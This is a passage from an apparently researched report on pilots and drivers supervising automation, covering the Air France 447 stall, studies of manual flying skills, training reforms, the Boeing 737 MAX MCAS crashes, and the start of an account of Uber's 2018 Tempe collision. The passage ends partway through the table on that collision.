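The captain left the cockpit for a rest at about 2:00 universal time, when most captains at the airline took theirs. The copilot in the right seat was flying and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left seat, who had 4,479 hours, monitored him. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced copilot his deputy and left no specific instructions for crossing the belt of storms ahead.

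At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The automatic thrust control disconnected too, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying took over and made such large corrections that the aircraft kept rocking from side to side. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

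A stall warning sounded briefly, and 11 seconds after the disconnection the monitoring pilot said, "We've lost the speeds." Both men had noticed the problem, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The monitoring pilot began reading messages from the central warning display, which had no message about the speeds disagreeing. When he noticed the climb, he told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but too little to stop the climb.

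The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The monitoring pilot then switched the right-hand display to another source of data, probably to help his colleague, but this prolonged the error on that display because the original source was about to recover.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet per minute.

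The stall warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning relied on angle-of-attack readings, which the system rejected whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped. To a pilot relying on the warning, pushing the nose down would have seemed to cause the stall and pulling up to end it, although pushing down was the correct response.

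This flaw did not cause the stall, which had developed while the warning was sounding. The flaw made the situation harder for the captain to understand, but the BEA thought it was already too late to recover when he came back to the cockpit. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

### Why he kept pulling

The BEA found the first pull on the stick fairly easy to explain. The disconnection had startled the pilot, the blocked probes had made his altitude display drop by about 300 feet, and he had never practised flying by hand at that height. The BEA found it harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or carrying out a climb he had wanted to make earlier.

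He may also have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast. About 50 seconds into the long stall warning, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", then cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots' theory courses presented flying too fast at altitude as being as dangerous as flying too slowly. The copilots' course and some training documents also linked buffet, a shaking of the aircraft, with both excessive and insufficient speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The warning display showed a maximum speed but no minimum.

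The pilot flying may also have been influenced by the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that shows where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and later returned by themselves, at times directing him to raise the nose. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires pilots to switch them off. He may have followed the bars, which would be automation bias, or believed that the computers were still protecting him from a stall, which would be mode confusion, even though the monitoring pilot had read out the change to alternate law. The flight recordings do not show which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

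The monitoring pilot had trouble seeing his colleague's control inputs because each pilot on an A330 has a small sidestick that the other cannot easily observe, especially at night. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning, and neither pilot silenced it.

### What the pilots had practised

Both copilots' training met the regulations, but it differed from the accident in ways that mattered.

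| What the flight required | What the copilots had practised |
|---|---|
| Recognising unreliable airspeed among many warning messages | A known exercise at low altitude, with disagreeing readings but no messages |
| Flying by hand at 35,000 feet | No such training at high altitude |
| Recognising an unexpected stall | Demonstrations at about 10,000 feet, which they knew were coming |
| Working together without a captain | No training specific to a crew of two copilots |

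Pilots in the simulator session knew that the exercise was about airspeed, so it tested only whether they could carry out the procedure. On Flight 447, the copilots first had to work out which procedure they needed, while the messages on the display kept changing.

The stall exercises had a similar weakness. A pilot who expects the warning and has already rehearsed the response learns little about how he will react when it surprises him. Practising at low altitude also encourages pilots to use full thrust to help the aircraft climb away. The pilot flying seems to have tried something like this, with full thrust and the nose up at about 12 degrees, but at 38,000 feet the engines had too little spare thrust for it to work.

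The pilot mainly lacked knowledge of which pitch and thrust to hold, and the confidence to hold them while the speed display was wrong. He rocked the aircraft from side to side, which suggests that he also lacked physical skill, but for the first few seconds he needed only small movements to keep the wings level. Alternate law still kept the aircraft close to level flight if the pilot left the nose alone, except in strong turbulence. He would soon have had to add thrust, because the automatic system had reduced it before disconnecting.

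In 1997 the captain had studied flight at 35,000 feet in a simulator for a different Airbus, in a session that also covered unreliable airspeed, so he had practised something closer to this failure than either pilot at the controls had.

### Why the BEA did not stop at pilot error

The BEA listed six events that led to the accident, and five of them were things the crew did or failed to do. It then looked at earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise to see whether other crews would have acted differently. Pilots in those cases had never carried out the emergency manoeuvre from the airspeed procedure, and almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant. The BEA therefore concluded that other crews might also ignore the first short warning.

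This comparison provides evidence of a kind that the Patriot and Vincennes inquiries mostly lacked, but it excuses only part of what happened. The earlier crews had also ignored the procedure and doubted the stall warning, yet their aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. Flight 447 differed in its steep climb and the pilot's continued nose-up inputs. The BEA could show that missing the procedure was normal, but it had much less evidence that many other pilots would have kept the nose up through 54 seconds of stall warning.

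The industry also missed a chance to learn from the earlier cases. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew that ice crystals could block the probes, and they concentrated on the equipment. Airbus and Air France had begun to fit a new model of probe, and the first aircraft received it two days before the accident. The European regulator had studied the icing problem and decided not to make the change compulsory. They all assumed that the written procedure covered the remaining risk, and none of them acted on the fact that crews were not using it.

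The BEA also criticised, more broadly, what it called the safety model. When designers and regulators classified a loss of airspeed readings as manageable, they assumed that pilots would first control the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, then find the right procedure. If surprise disrupts the first step, the other two fail as well. Assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise a fault became an issue again in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

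Inspections were unlikely to reveal weak flying skills, because French authorities made about 80 a year at an airline with 350,000 flights, and crews knew what inspectors wanted to see. Air France's own review of several events and accidents found that some long-haul and newly trained pilots had poor flying skills. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including regular stall exercises at high altitude and training in how to handle surprise. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which the pilots of Flight 447 did not have.

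### The same errors in a larger sample

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is the broadest attempt to find out how often pilots have trouble with manual flight, which a single accident cannot show. The working group wrote it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The group's members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities. They reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports that pilots and controllers submitted to a confidential reporting system. They also used data from 9,155 ordinary flights with trained observers in the cockpit, and interviewed 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

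Investigators identified manual-handling errors in more than 60% of the 26 accidents (at least 16) and errors in selecting an autopilot mode in 27% (seven). In over half, they found that pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. An accident could fall into more than one of these categories.

The figure for manual handling includes errors other than poor hand-flying, such as the wrong flap setting, the wrong engine power and failure to stop before a runway. A pilot with excellent control of the aircraft can still make some of these errors. The figure also does not show that manual skills had declined. Almost every organisation the group interviewed worried about a decline, but few had direct evidence, because airlines rarely measured manual skill.

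The group warned that its percentages did not show how often such errors occur in flight. The 60% comes from a small set of accidents chosen because they involved managing the flight path, so one would expect to find trouble with flying or automation in them. The group accepted the original investigators' findings without re-examining the data. It considered only accidents with a final report by July 2009, which excludes Air France 447.

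The observed flights are more useful because they include days when nothing went wrong. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents but more than half of the major incidents, in which the group believed the pilots had prevented something worse. Agencies may be more likely to investigate an incident when equipment fails, which would inflate the figure for incidents. Even so, the data show that pilots routinely deal with faults, which would not be apparent from accident files alone.

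They also show that when an aircraft approached the runway too fast, too high or otherwise out of limits, crews broke off the landing and climbed away (a go-around) in only 3% of cases. In 98% of those go-arounds, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Most of these deviations were probably minor, since the flights continued normally. But go-arounds are a standard part of training, so the 98% figure suggests that a periodic simulator session may not be enough to maintain a rarely used skill.

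### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this concern with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The conditions ranged from using the full automatic system, to flying by hand with the flight director, to the hardest, flying by hand with only the basic instruments. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers recorded the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

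The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that this was true even of those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot must build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

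These results fit Air France 447 quite well. The copilots' most damaging failures were not recognising what had happened and not working out what the aircraft was doing. But the simulator pilots knew researchers were watching them, so they faced less of a shock than a crew whose autopilot disconnects at night in a storm. A pilot who controls an aircraft well when calm may still overcorrect when startled, as the pilot flying Air France 447 did.

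The study also did not test the same pilots earlier, so it is unclear whether those who navigated badly had lost the skill or had never been good at it. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on did worse at the mental tasks. Staying engaged may preserve the skill, or pilots who are better at navigation may find it easier to pay attention.

A larger study of hand-flying had less reassuring results. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, who published the study in 2016, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without the flight director. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school did. Long-haul pilots are at a disadvantage because they make few landings. The monitoring pilot on Flight 447 had made nine in six months, and he had flown the outbound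 leg to Rio partly to keep his qualification current.

The two studies are compatible because they used different standards. A pilot who has not practised for months may stray further from the ideal path but still avoid an error large enough for Casner's team to count. The studies suggest that hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but remains usable in experienced pilots, while the mental skills it requires are more easily lost. Future pilots who spend their whole careers with automation may have less skill to retain, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators, so these findings may not apply to them.

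### What the remedies ask pilots to do

Upset prevention and recovery training prepares pilots for the kind of event that killed the passengers of Flight 447. An upset is an unintended departure from the attitudes and speeds of normal flight. Pilots first learn to notice the early signs, such as speed falling as the nose rises, and to correct them while a small control movement is enough. They then practise recovery. For a stall, FAA guidance tells the pilot to disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, push the nose down until the warning stops, and only then level the wings, adjust the thrust, retract the speedbrakes and return to the intended path. The pilot flying on Flight 447 added thrust and tried to level the wings, but he did not keep the nose down.

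Manual-flying policies are meant to keep pilots in practice between simulator sessions. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand and make sure company policy allows it. For example, a captain might choose a quiet airport in good weather, switch off the autopilot during the descent and fly to the runway while the other pilot monitors.

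The benefit of switching off the autopilot depends on what else the pilot switches off. A pilot who follows the flight director practises controlling the aircraft, but the computer still works out where to go. Casner's results suggest that pilots also need to practise navigating without the computer, because they had trouble with that. Airline pilots almost never fly by hand at cruising altitude, so they have to learn to do that in a simulator.

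The monitoring pilot, who is not flying, has to know the intended path, compare it with the instruments and say when the two differ. If the other pilot does not respond, the monitoring pilot repeats the warning more firmly and, if necessary, takes control. On Flight 447, the monitoring pilot noticed the climb, and the BEA thought his instructions would have been enough for the moment if his colleague had followed them. But he told the pilot flying to descend without giving a target pitch or altitude, then went back to diagnosing the fault. He later took control for a few seconds, and the pilot flying took it back without either of them announcing it.

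Standard callouts are fixed phrases that pilots say at set points or when they see a particular deviation. They are meant to make both pilots aware of what has changed and to prompt a known response. A pilot who sees the airspeed reading disappear might call "unreliable airspeed" so that the other pilot knows which procedure to start. In the documents it examined, the BEA found no callout for the actions to take in a stall. On Flight 447, neither copilot said aloud that the flight director had changed mode.

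The FAA groups these remedies under flight path management, meaning everything pilots do to keep the aircraft where it should be and at the right speed. An FAA presentation includes manual flight, management of automation, monitoring, energy and go-arounds under this heading. An advisory committee on airline training took up the working group's findings and, in the FAA's *Recommendation 16-10*, unanimously adopted proposals for airlines' policies and procedures. The agency issued a circular on flight path management in 2022. The aim is for pilots to decide what the aircraft should do, then choose how much automation to use. Several airlines had told the working group that they had taught pilots to watch the autopilot's modes so closely that the pilots gave too little attention to the flight path.

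### What the rules require

The table gives the position for US airlines.

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Upset and stall training | Compulsory in a simulator since March 2019, including full stalls and loss of reliable airspeed |
| Manual flying | Compulsory in a simulator for departures and arrivals, but only encouraged on passenger flights |
| Monitoring | Compulsory since March 2019, with each airline setting the details |
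| Standard callouts | Recommended in FAA guidance, with each airline writing its own |
| Flight path management policy | Recommended in the 2022 circular |

The US training rule resulted more from another stall accident, near Buffalo in February 2009, after which Congress ordered the FAA to act. In Europe, upset training became part of airline pilots' regular training in 2016. Since December 2019, new pilots there must also take an upset course in a real aeroplane before they qualify on their first airliner that needs two pilots. The course exposes them to forces and fear that a simulator cannot fully reproduce, but simulator practice is still useful because a small training aircraft does not behave like an airliner at 38,000 feet.

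### Whether the remedies work

Most of the direct evidence comes from simulators. In an experiment Annemarie Landman and colleagues published in 2017, airline pilots followed the steps of a stall recovery less completely when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. This supports the BEA's complaint about predictable exercises. In 2018 the same researchers reported that pilots trained with varied, unannounced faults handled a new surprise better than pilots trained with predictable ones. An airline may therefore meet the rule by adding full stalls to its course, but still leave its crews unprepared if it announces each one.

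These experiments were small and tested pilots soon after training, whereas an airline pilot may go years before needing the skill. The results are a good reason to make training less predictable, but they cannot show how much of the benefit lasts or how many accidents it prevents.

The evidence for callouts is mixed. When the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group examined observers' notes from ordinary flights, it found that calling out and cross-checking modes did not fully protect crews from mode confusion. The crews who avoided it had worked out beforehand what the automation would do and discussed it. A callout can become a mindless habit, like filling in the plant logs that Bainbridge described. Some airlines also found frequent callouts distracting. A short briefing about what the autopilot will do next may help more than another callout, although the briefing may not be the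 cause of those crews' success, since better crews may simply brief more.

Pilots, like the operators of other automated systems described earlier, have little incentive to monitor. The observers' notes showed that crews who failed to cross-check properly rarely ended up off their path, because the equipment was so reliable. A legal duty to monitor does not change that incentive, and crews will monitor more carefully than usual when an inspector is in the cockpit. Exercises in which the automation goes wrong without warning would at least give pilots a reason to monitor it, though they might also lead pilots to distrust it, as Bainbridge warned.

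Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether the new training has improved pilots' responses. Fatal stalls in airliners are so rare that several years without one would prove little. Airlines also replaced the vulnerable probes, revised their procedures and introduced the training within about a decade, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. If fewer aircraft now lose their speed readings, accidents of this kind will become rarer even if pilots respond no better than before.

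A better measure would be how crews respond when airspeed readings fail on flights that don't end in an accident. Flight recorders store the pitch, the thrust and whether the pilots switched off the flight director, so airlines could count how many crews follow the procedure and compare those who trained before and after the new rules. Before 2009, crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise were not using the emergency manoeuvre at all, so even a modest improvement should be visible.

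## The Boeing 737 MAX and the reactions expected of its pilots

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and all 346 people aboard died. On each flight, a wrong reading from one sensor set off a computer function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The company assumed pilots would treat an MCAS failure as a familiar fault and respond within seconds.

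### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Pilots change its angle, or trim it, so that the aircraft holds its pitch without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces along the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, it can overpower the elevators.

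The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by trimming the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

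Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later, so a sensor stuck on a high reading could activate it repeatedly.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed flight and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The maximum movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing did not revise its safety assessment for the change, because it considered high speed the critical case. The review panel came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

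MCAS also bypassed a safeguard from older 737s, on which pulling the column back interrupted automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so on the MAX this natural reaction no longer stopped the nose-down trim.

### Why Boeing left it out of the manuals

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need only a short computer course to fly the MAX, because simulator sessions are expensive. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The committee also found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could increase the certification and training work.

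In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the draft pilots' manual. He argued that it operated far outside normal flight and that pilots would not notice it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that, because of the removal, the FAA board responsible for training was not fully aware of MCAS and could not judge what pilots needed to learn. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022.

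Lion Air asked about simulator training in 2017, and Boeing talked the airline out of it. A session then might not have helped much, since instructors could not teach a function that Boeing had not described to them. Boeing also acknowledged in 2019 that MAX simulators had not properly reproduced the effort of trimming by hand. The commercial pressure probably did more harm by giving Boeing a reason to play down MCAS than by depriving pilots of simulator time.

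### The four-second argument

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the rating determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to cope.

Boeing reasoned that pilots would see the trim wheel beside them turning, feel the column getting heavier or notice the nose dropping. They would pull back and use the trim switches to remove the force on the column. If the trimming continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out that procedure from memory. They would hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, cut off the electric trim with two switches, then trim by turning the wheel by hand.

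FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would restore the trim after each.

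Boeing tested pilots' responses to the failure in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, without simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore did not experience the other effects that the bad reading has on a real flight, where it also corrupts one side's airspeed and altitude displays and sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall. Even so, the House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic. This was a good reason to test other pilots, although one pilot's time does not show what is typical.

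The argument was also partly circular. Boeing used the pilots' expected response to justify the moderate rating, and the rating then reduced the need for a second sensor or for training that would have made that response more likely.

### What three crews did

The failure occurred on three flights, because the Lion Air aircraft had flown with it the evening before it crashed.

| Boeing's assumption | Lion Air, evening before | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
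|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots recognise unwanted trim quickly | After several activations | They never identified it | After two activations |
| They trim away the force on the column | Yes | The captain mostly did, the first officer did not | Only partly |
| They complete the runaway procedure | Yes | No | They cut off the electric trim but could not trim by hand |

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, traces the fault on the Lion Air aircraft to its left angle-of-attack sensor, which engineers in Denpasar had replaced with one that read 21 degrees too high. The installation test did not reveal the error. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), investigators found that a Florida repair firm, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated the sensor. Xtra disputed related findings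 by the FAA.

On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain cut off the electric trim after several activations. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it off again. From this he could tell where the fault was, although he had never heard of MCAS. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit also helped him.

The crew then flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker going. Afterwards they reported some of the faults, but not the stick shaker or that they had used the cutout switches. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could have pointed the engineers to the cause, but it did not work on this aircraft. As on the Gettysburg, the next crew took over without knowing what the last one had found.

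The stick shaker started again the next morning as Flight 610 lifted its nose, and within 40 seconds the first officer reported that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. MCAS activated when the flaps finished retracting. The captain first used his trim switches about 11 seconds later. By then the stabiliser had moved 2.3 degrees, twice as far as Boeing calculated it would move in four seconds.

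He had also asked for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes. He could not have learned about this effect from his manual. The crew later retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS became active again.

The first officer was busy dealing with conflicting airspeed readings. The captain had called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed about a minute after take-off, but the first officer took another three minutes and 40 seconds to find and start reading the checklist. Air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings, although the first officer had told them about a flight control problem.

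Over about six minutes, the captain countered more than 20 nose-down movements of the stabiliser. For most of that time he used the trim switch to relieve the force on the column, as Boeing had assumed a pilot would. This may have hidden the fault from him, because each press of the switch seemed to solve the problem. Boeing had also expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement, but MCAS moved it intermittently.

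The captain then handed control to the first officer, and KNKT's timeline records no warning about the constant trimming. The first officer's corrections were mostly shorter than the captain's. Within 50 seconds the stabiliser had moved five degrees nose-down and he was pulling with a force of 93 pounds (42 kg). The aircraft hit the sea a minute after he took over.

According to his training records, he had difficulty with manual flight, misunderstood stall recovery and, in 2014, failed to identify the right checklist. These weaknesses probably mattered, but he had passed his checks and was legally qualified. A safety argument that relies on pilots has to work for the weakest pilot an airline is allowed to assign. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing entries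 in the maintenance log.

The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim and that they should use the runaway stabiliser procedure. The captain used his trim switches about 12 seconds after the first activation began, but only partly reversed the nose-down trim. The first officer called for the cutout switches after a second activation, about 35 seconds after the trim trouble began.

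The cutout stopped MCAS but left the nose trimmed down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. They tried to turn the trim wheel by hand but could not. About 32 seconds before impact, someone used the electric trim briefly, so the crew had probably switched it back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

The previous Lion Air flight is good evidence that pilots could survive this failure without special training, but it does not support Boeing's four-second timing. None of the three crews completed the procedure nearly that fast, and only one completed it successfully.

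### Where the assumed times came from

The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies supporting the one-second and three-second figures and found none. It traced the three-second figure to a time, decades earlier, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly. The figures also described test pilots who knew which failure was coming. The review cites a 2013 study in which Stephen Casner and two colleagues found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

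The panel also found that Boeing had not identified MCAS as needing to meet the rule on whether crews can safely use a system, so nobody designed human-factors tests for it. Information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. Boeing had justified some exceptions to newer rules by citing the MAX's similarity to the older 737. This justification assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the older model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to it as a new pilot. The panel heard reports of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf.

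The panel's members did not have to agree on their recommendations, and they had only preliminary accident reports. They wanted the FAA to base the reaction times it expects of pilots on scientific studies that allow for surprise, and to rely less on pilots as the main protection against a hazard.

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to require the same for other airliners whose makers had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations called for design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and for a requirement to install those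 systems.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause of the crash. It attributed the sensor failure to an electrical fault that it linked to the aircraft's production, and criticised Boeing's training and information for pilots.

The NTSB agreed with the Ethiopian report that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of thrust. It also faulted the airline for not preparing its pilots to follow the guidance issued after the Lion Air crash. The report did not include the NTSB's full comments, so the agency published them itself. It later added that the sensor had most likely failed because a bird hit it.

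The BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, also thought the report said too little about the crew. It said the pilots had not carried out the stall-recovery or unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS first activated, and that the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot. The crew had also left the engines at take-off thrust, and the aircraft flew well above its maximum speed. This mattered because, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review had explained, the trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase.

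In the crew's defence, they had quickly recognised the fault and used the cutout switches, which Flight 610's crew never used. The guidance issued after the Lion Air crash said pilots could use the electric trim to reduce the column forces before cutting it off, but this was in a note, not a required step. A pilot who has the stick shaker going and has just learned that the trim is driving the aircraft towards the ground has an obvious reason to cut it off immediately.

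All of these agencies had some stake in the findings. Ethiopia owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built and approved the aircraft. The BEA had less at stake, and its agreement with the NTSB makes it hard to deny that the crew made serious errors. But those errors do not justify Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. The NTSB had concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not properly considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, which helps explain why such errors were likely.

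### What changed before the MAX flew again

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim MCAS could apply as its first three safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ too much. It allows only one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it leaves pilots enough control to hold the nose up with the column alone.

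Boeing also revised eight emergency checklists. Under the revised checklist for a runaway stabiliser, pilots control the airspeed and reduce the column force with electric trim before they use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew missed these steps. Before flying the MAX, pilots must also complete simulator training that includes a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off and trimming by hand.

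Boeing resisted compulsory simulator training until January 2020. The New York Times reported that Boeing changed its position after tests in which many airline pilots did not use the correct procedures and relied on their flying skills instead. The results further weakened Boeing's original argument, because these pilots knew they were being tested.

The software changes are likely to have reduced the danger much more than the training, since pilots should now almost never face this failure. The later safety record will therefore be weak evidence of the training's effect, as it was after the speed probes were replaced following Air France 447. The constant false stall warning from the stick shaker was harder to deal with. European regulators let crews silence it by pulling a circuit breaker, and in 2022 Congress required Boeing to provide a way to shut it off.

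### Boeing, Airbus and who has the last word

Kahn and colleagues use the MAX and Air France 447 to compare how the two manufacturers divide authority between pilot and machine. Airbus sets "hard" limits, which stop a pilot from flying the aircraft into dangerous conditions. Boeing prefers "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits. They judge that either approach can be safe if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

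With hard limits, a pilot may keep relying on a protection that has switched off, as the pilot flying Air France 447 may have done. Soft limits avoid this problem, but they let a pilot ignore a correct warning and stall the aircraft.

Hard limits can also act on bad data. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze, and the computers rejected the correct one. The stall protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew steadied it. They later disabled the protection by switching off part of the air data system. More sensors reduce the risk of a false reading but do not remove it.

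Like a faulty hard limit, MCAS acted against the pilots on false information, but Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and stop it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it may have broken Boeing's own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. MCAS bypassed the column switch, so a habit that worked on the older 737 failed on the MAX, which supports their suggestion.

### What a procedure can stand in for

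A written procedure can work even when pilots don't know the cause of a problem. The crew on the evening before the Lion Air crash did not know that MCAS existed, but the cutout switches still worked. A procedure can also reduce reliance on memory and put steps in the right order, as the revised checklist does. But pilots have to recognise the situation before they can start the right procedure. On Flight 610, the first officer spent minutes on a checklist for one of the symptoms, but the failure that led to the fatal crash required a different checklist.

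A procedure cannot replace a second sensor or give a pilot the strength to turn a jammed trim wheel. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying with revised instructions while Boeing worked on the software. The House committee obtained an FAA analysis from December 2018 that predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. According to the committee's chairman, the FAA had assumed that 99 in 100 crews would follow the new instructions and respond correctly within ten seconds. One crash cannot disprove that estimate, but the FAA could have tested it by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms sounding.

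## Drivers who supervise automated cars

Boeing assumed that airline pilots would react to a failure within about four seconds. Someone supervising an automated car may have no more time than that, and a car owner's only preparation may be the manual. In 2018 a paid test driver in Tempe, Arizona, failed to notice a pedestrian crossing in front of her car. In 2024 two Ford owners failed to react to vehicles that had stopped in their lanes. All three drivers were probably looking at screens in the seconds before the crashes, even though the test driver had completed three weeks of training.

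### Which cars need someone to watch

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels of automation, from zero to five. At level two, called partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are level two systems. From level three upwards, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, although at level three a person must still take over when the car signals them to.

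If a driverless service's car crashes, there is no driver to blame, so investigators have to look at the company's design and testing and at any staff who monitor the cars remotely. Private owners in the United States were in a different position as of March 2026, when Newsday reported that nobody was selling fully autonomous vehicles to the public there.

Uber was developing the Tempe car to drive itself on chosen routes, which would be level four, but during testing it still needed a person to watch it. Its operator therefore had much the same job as an owner using Autopilot.

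### What the Tempe car detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit a woman at 39 mph in Tempe and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

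| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
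| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around her |
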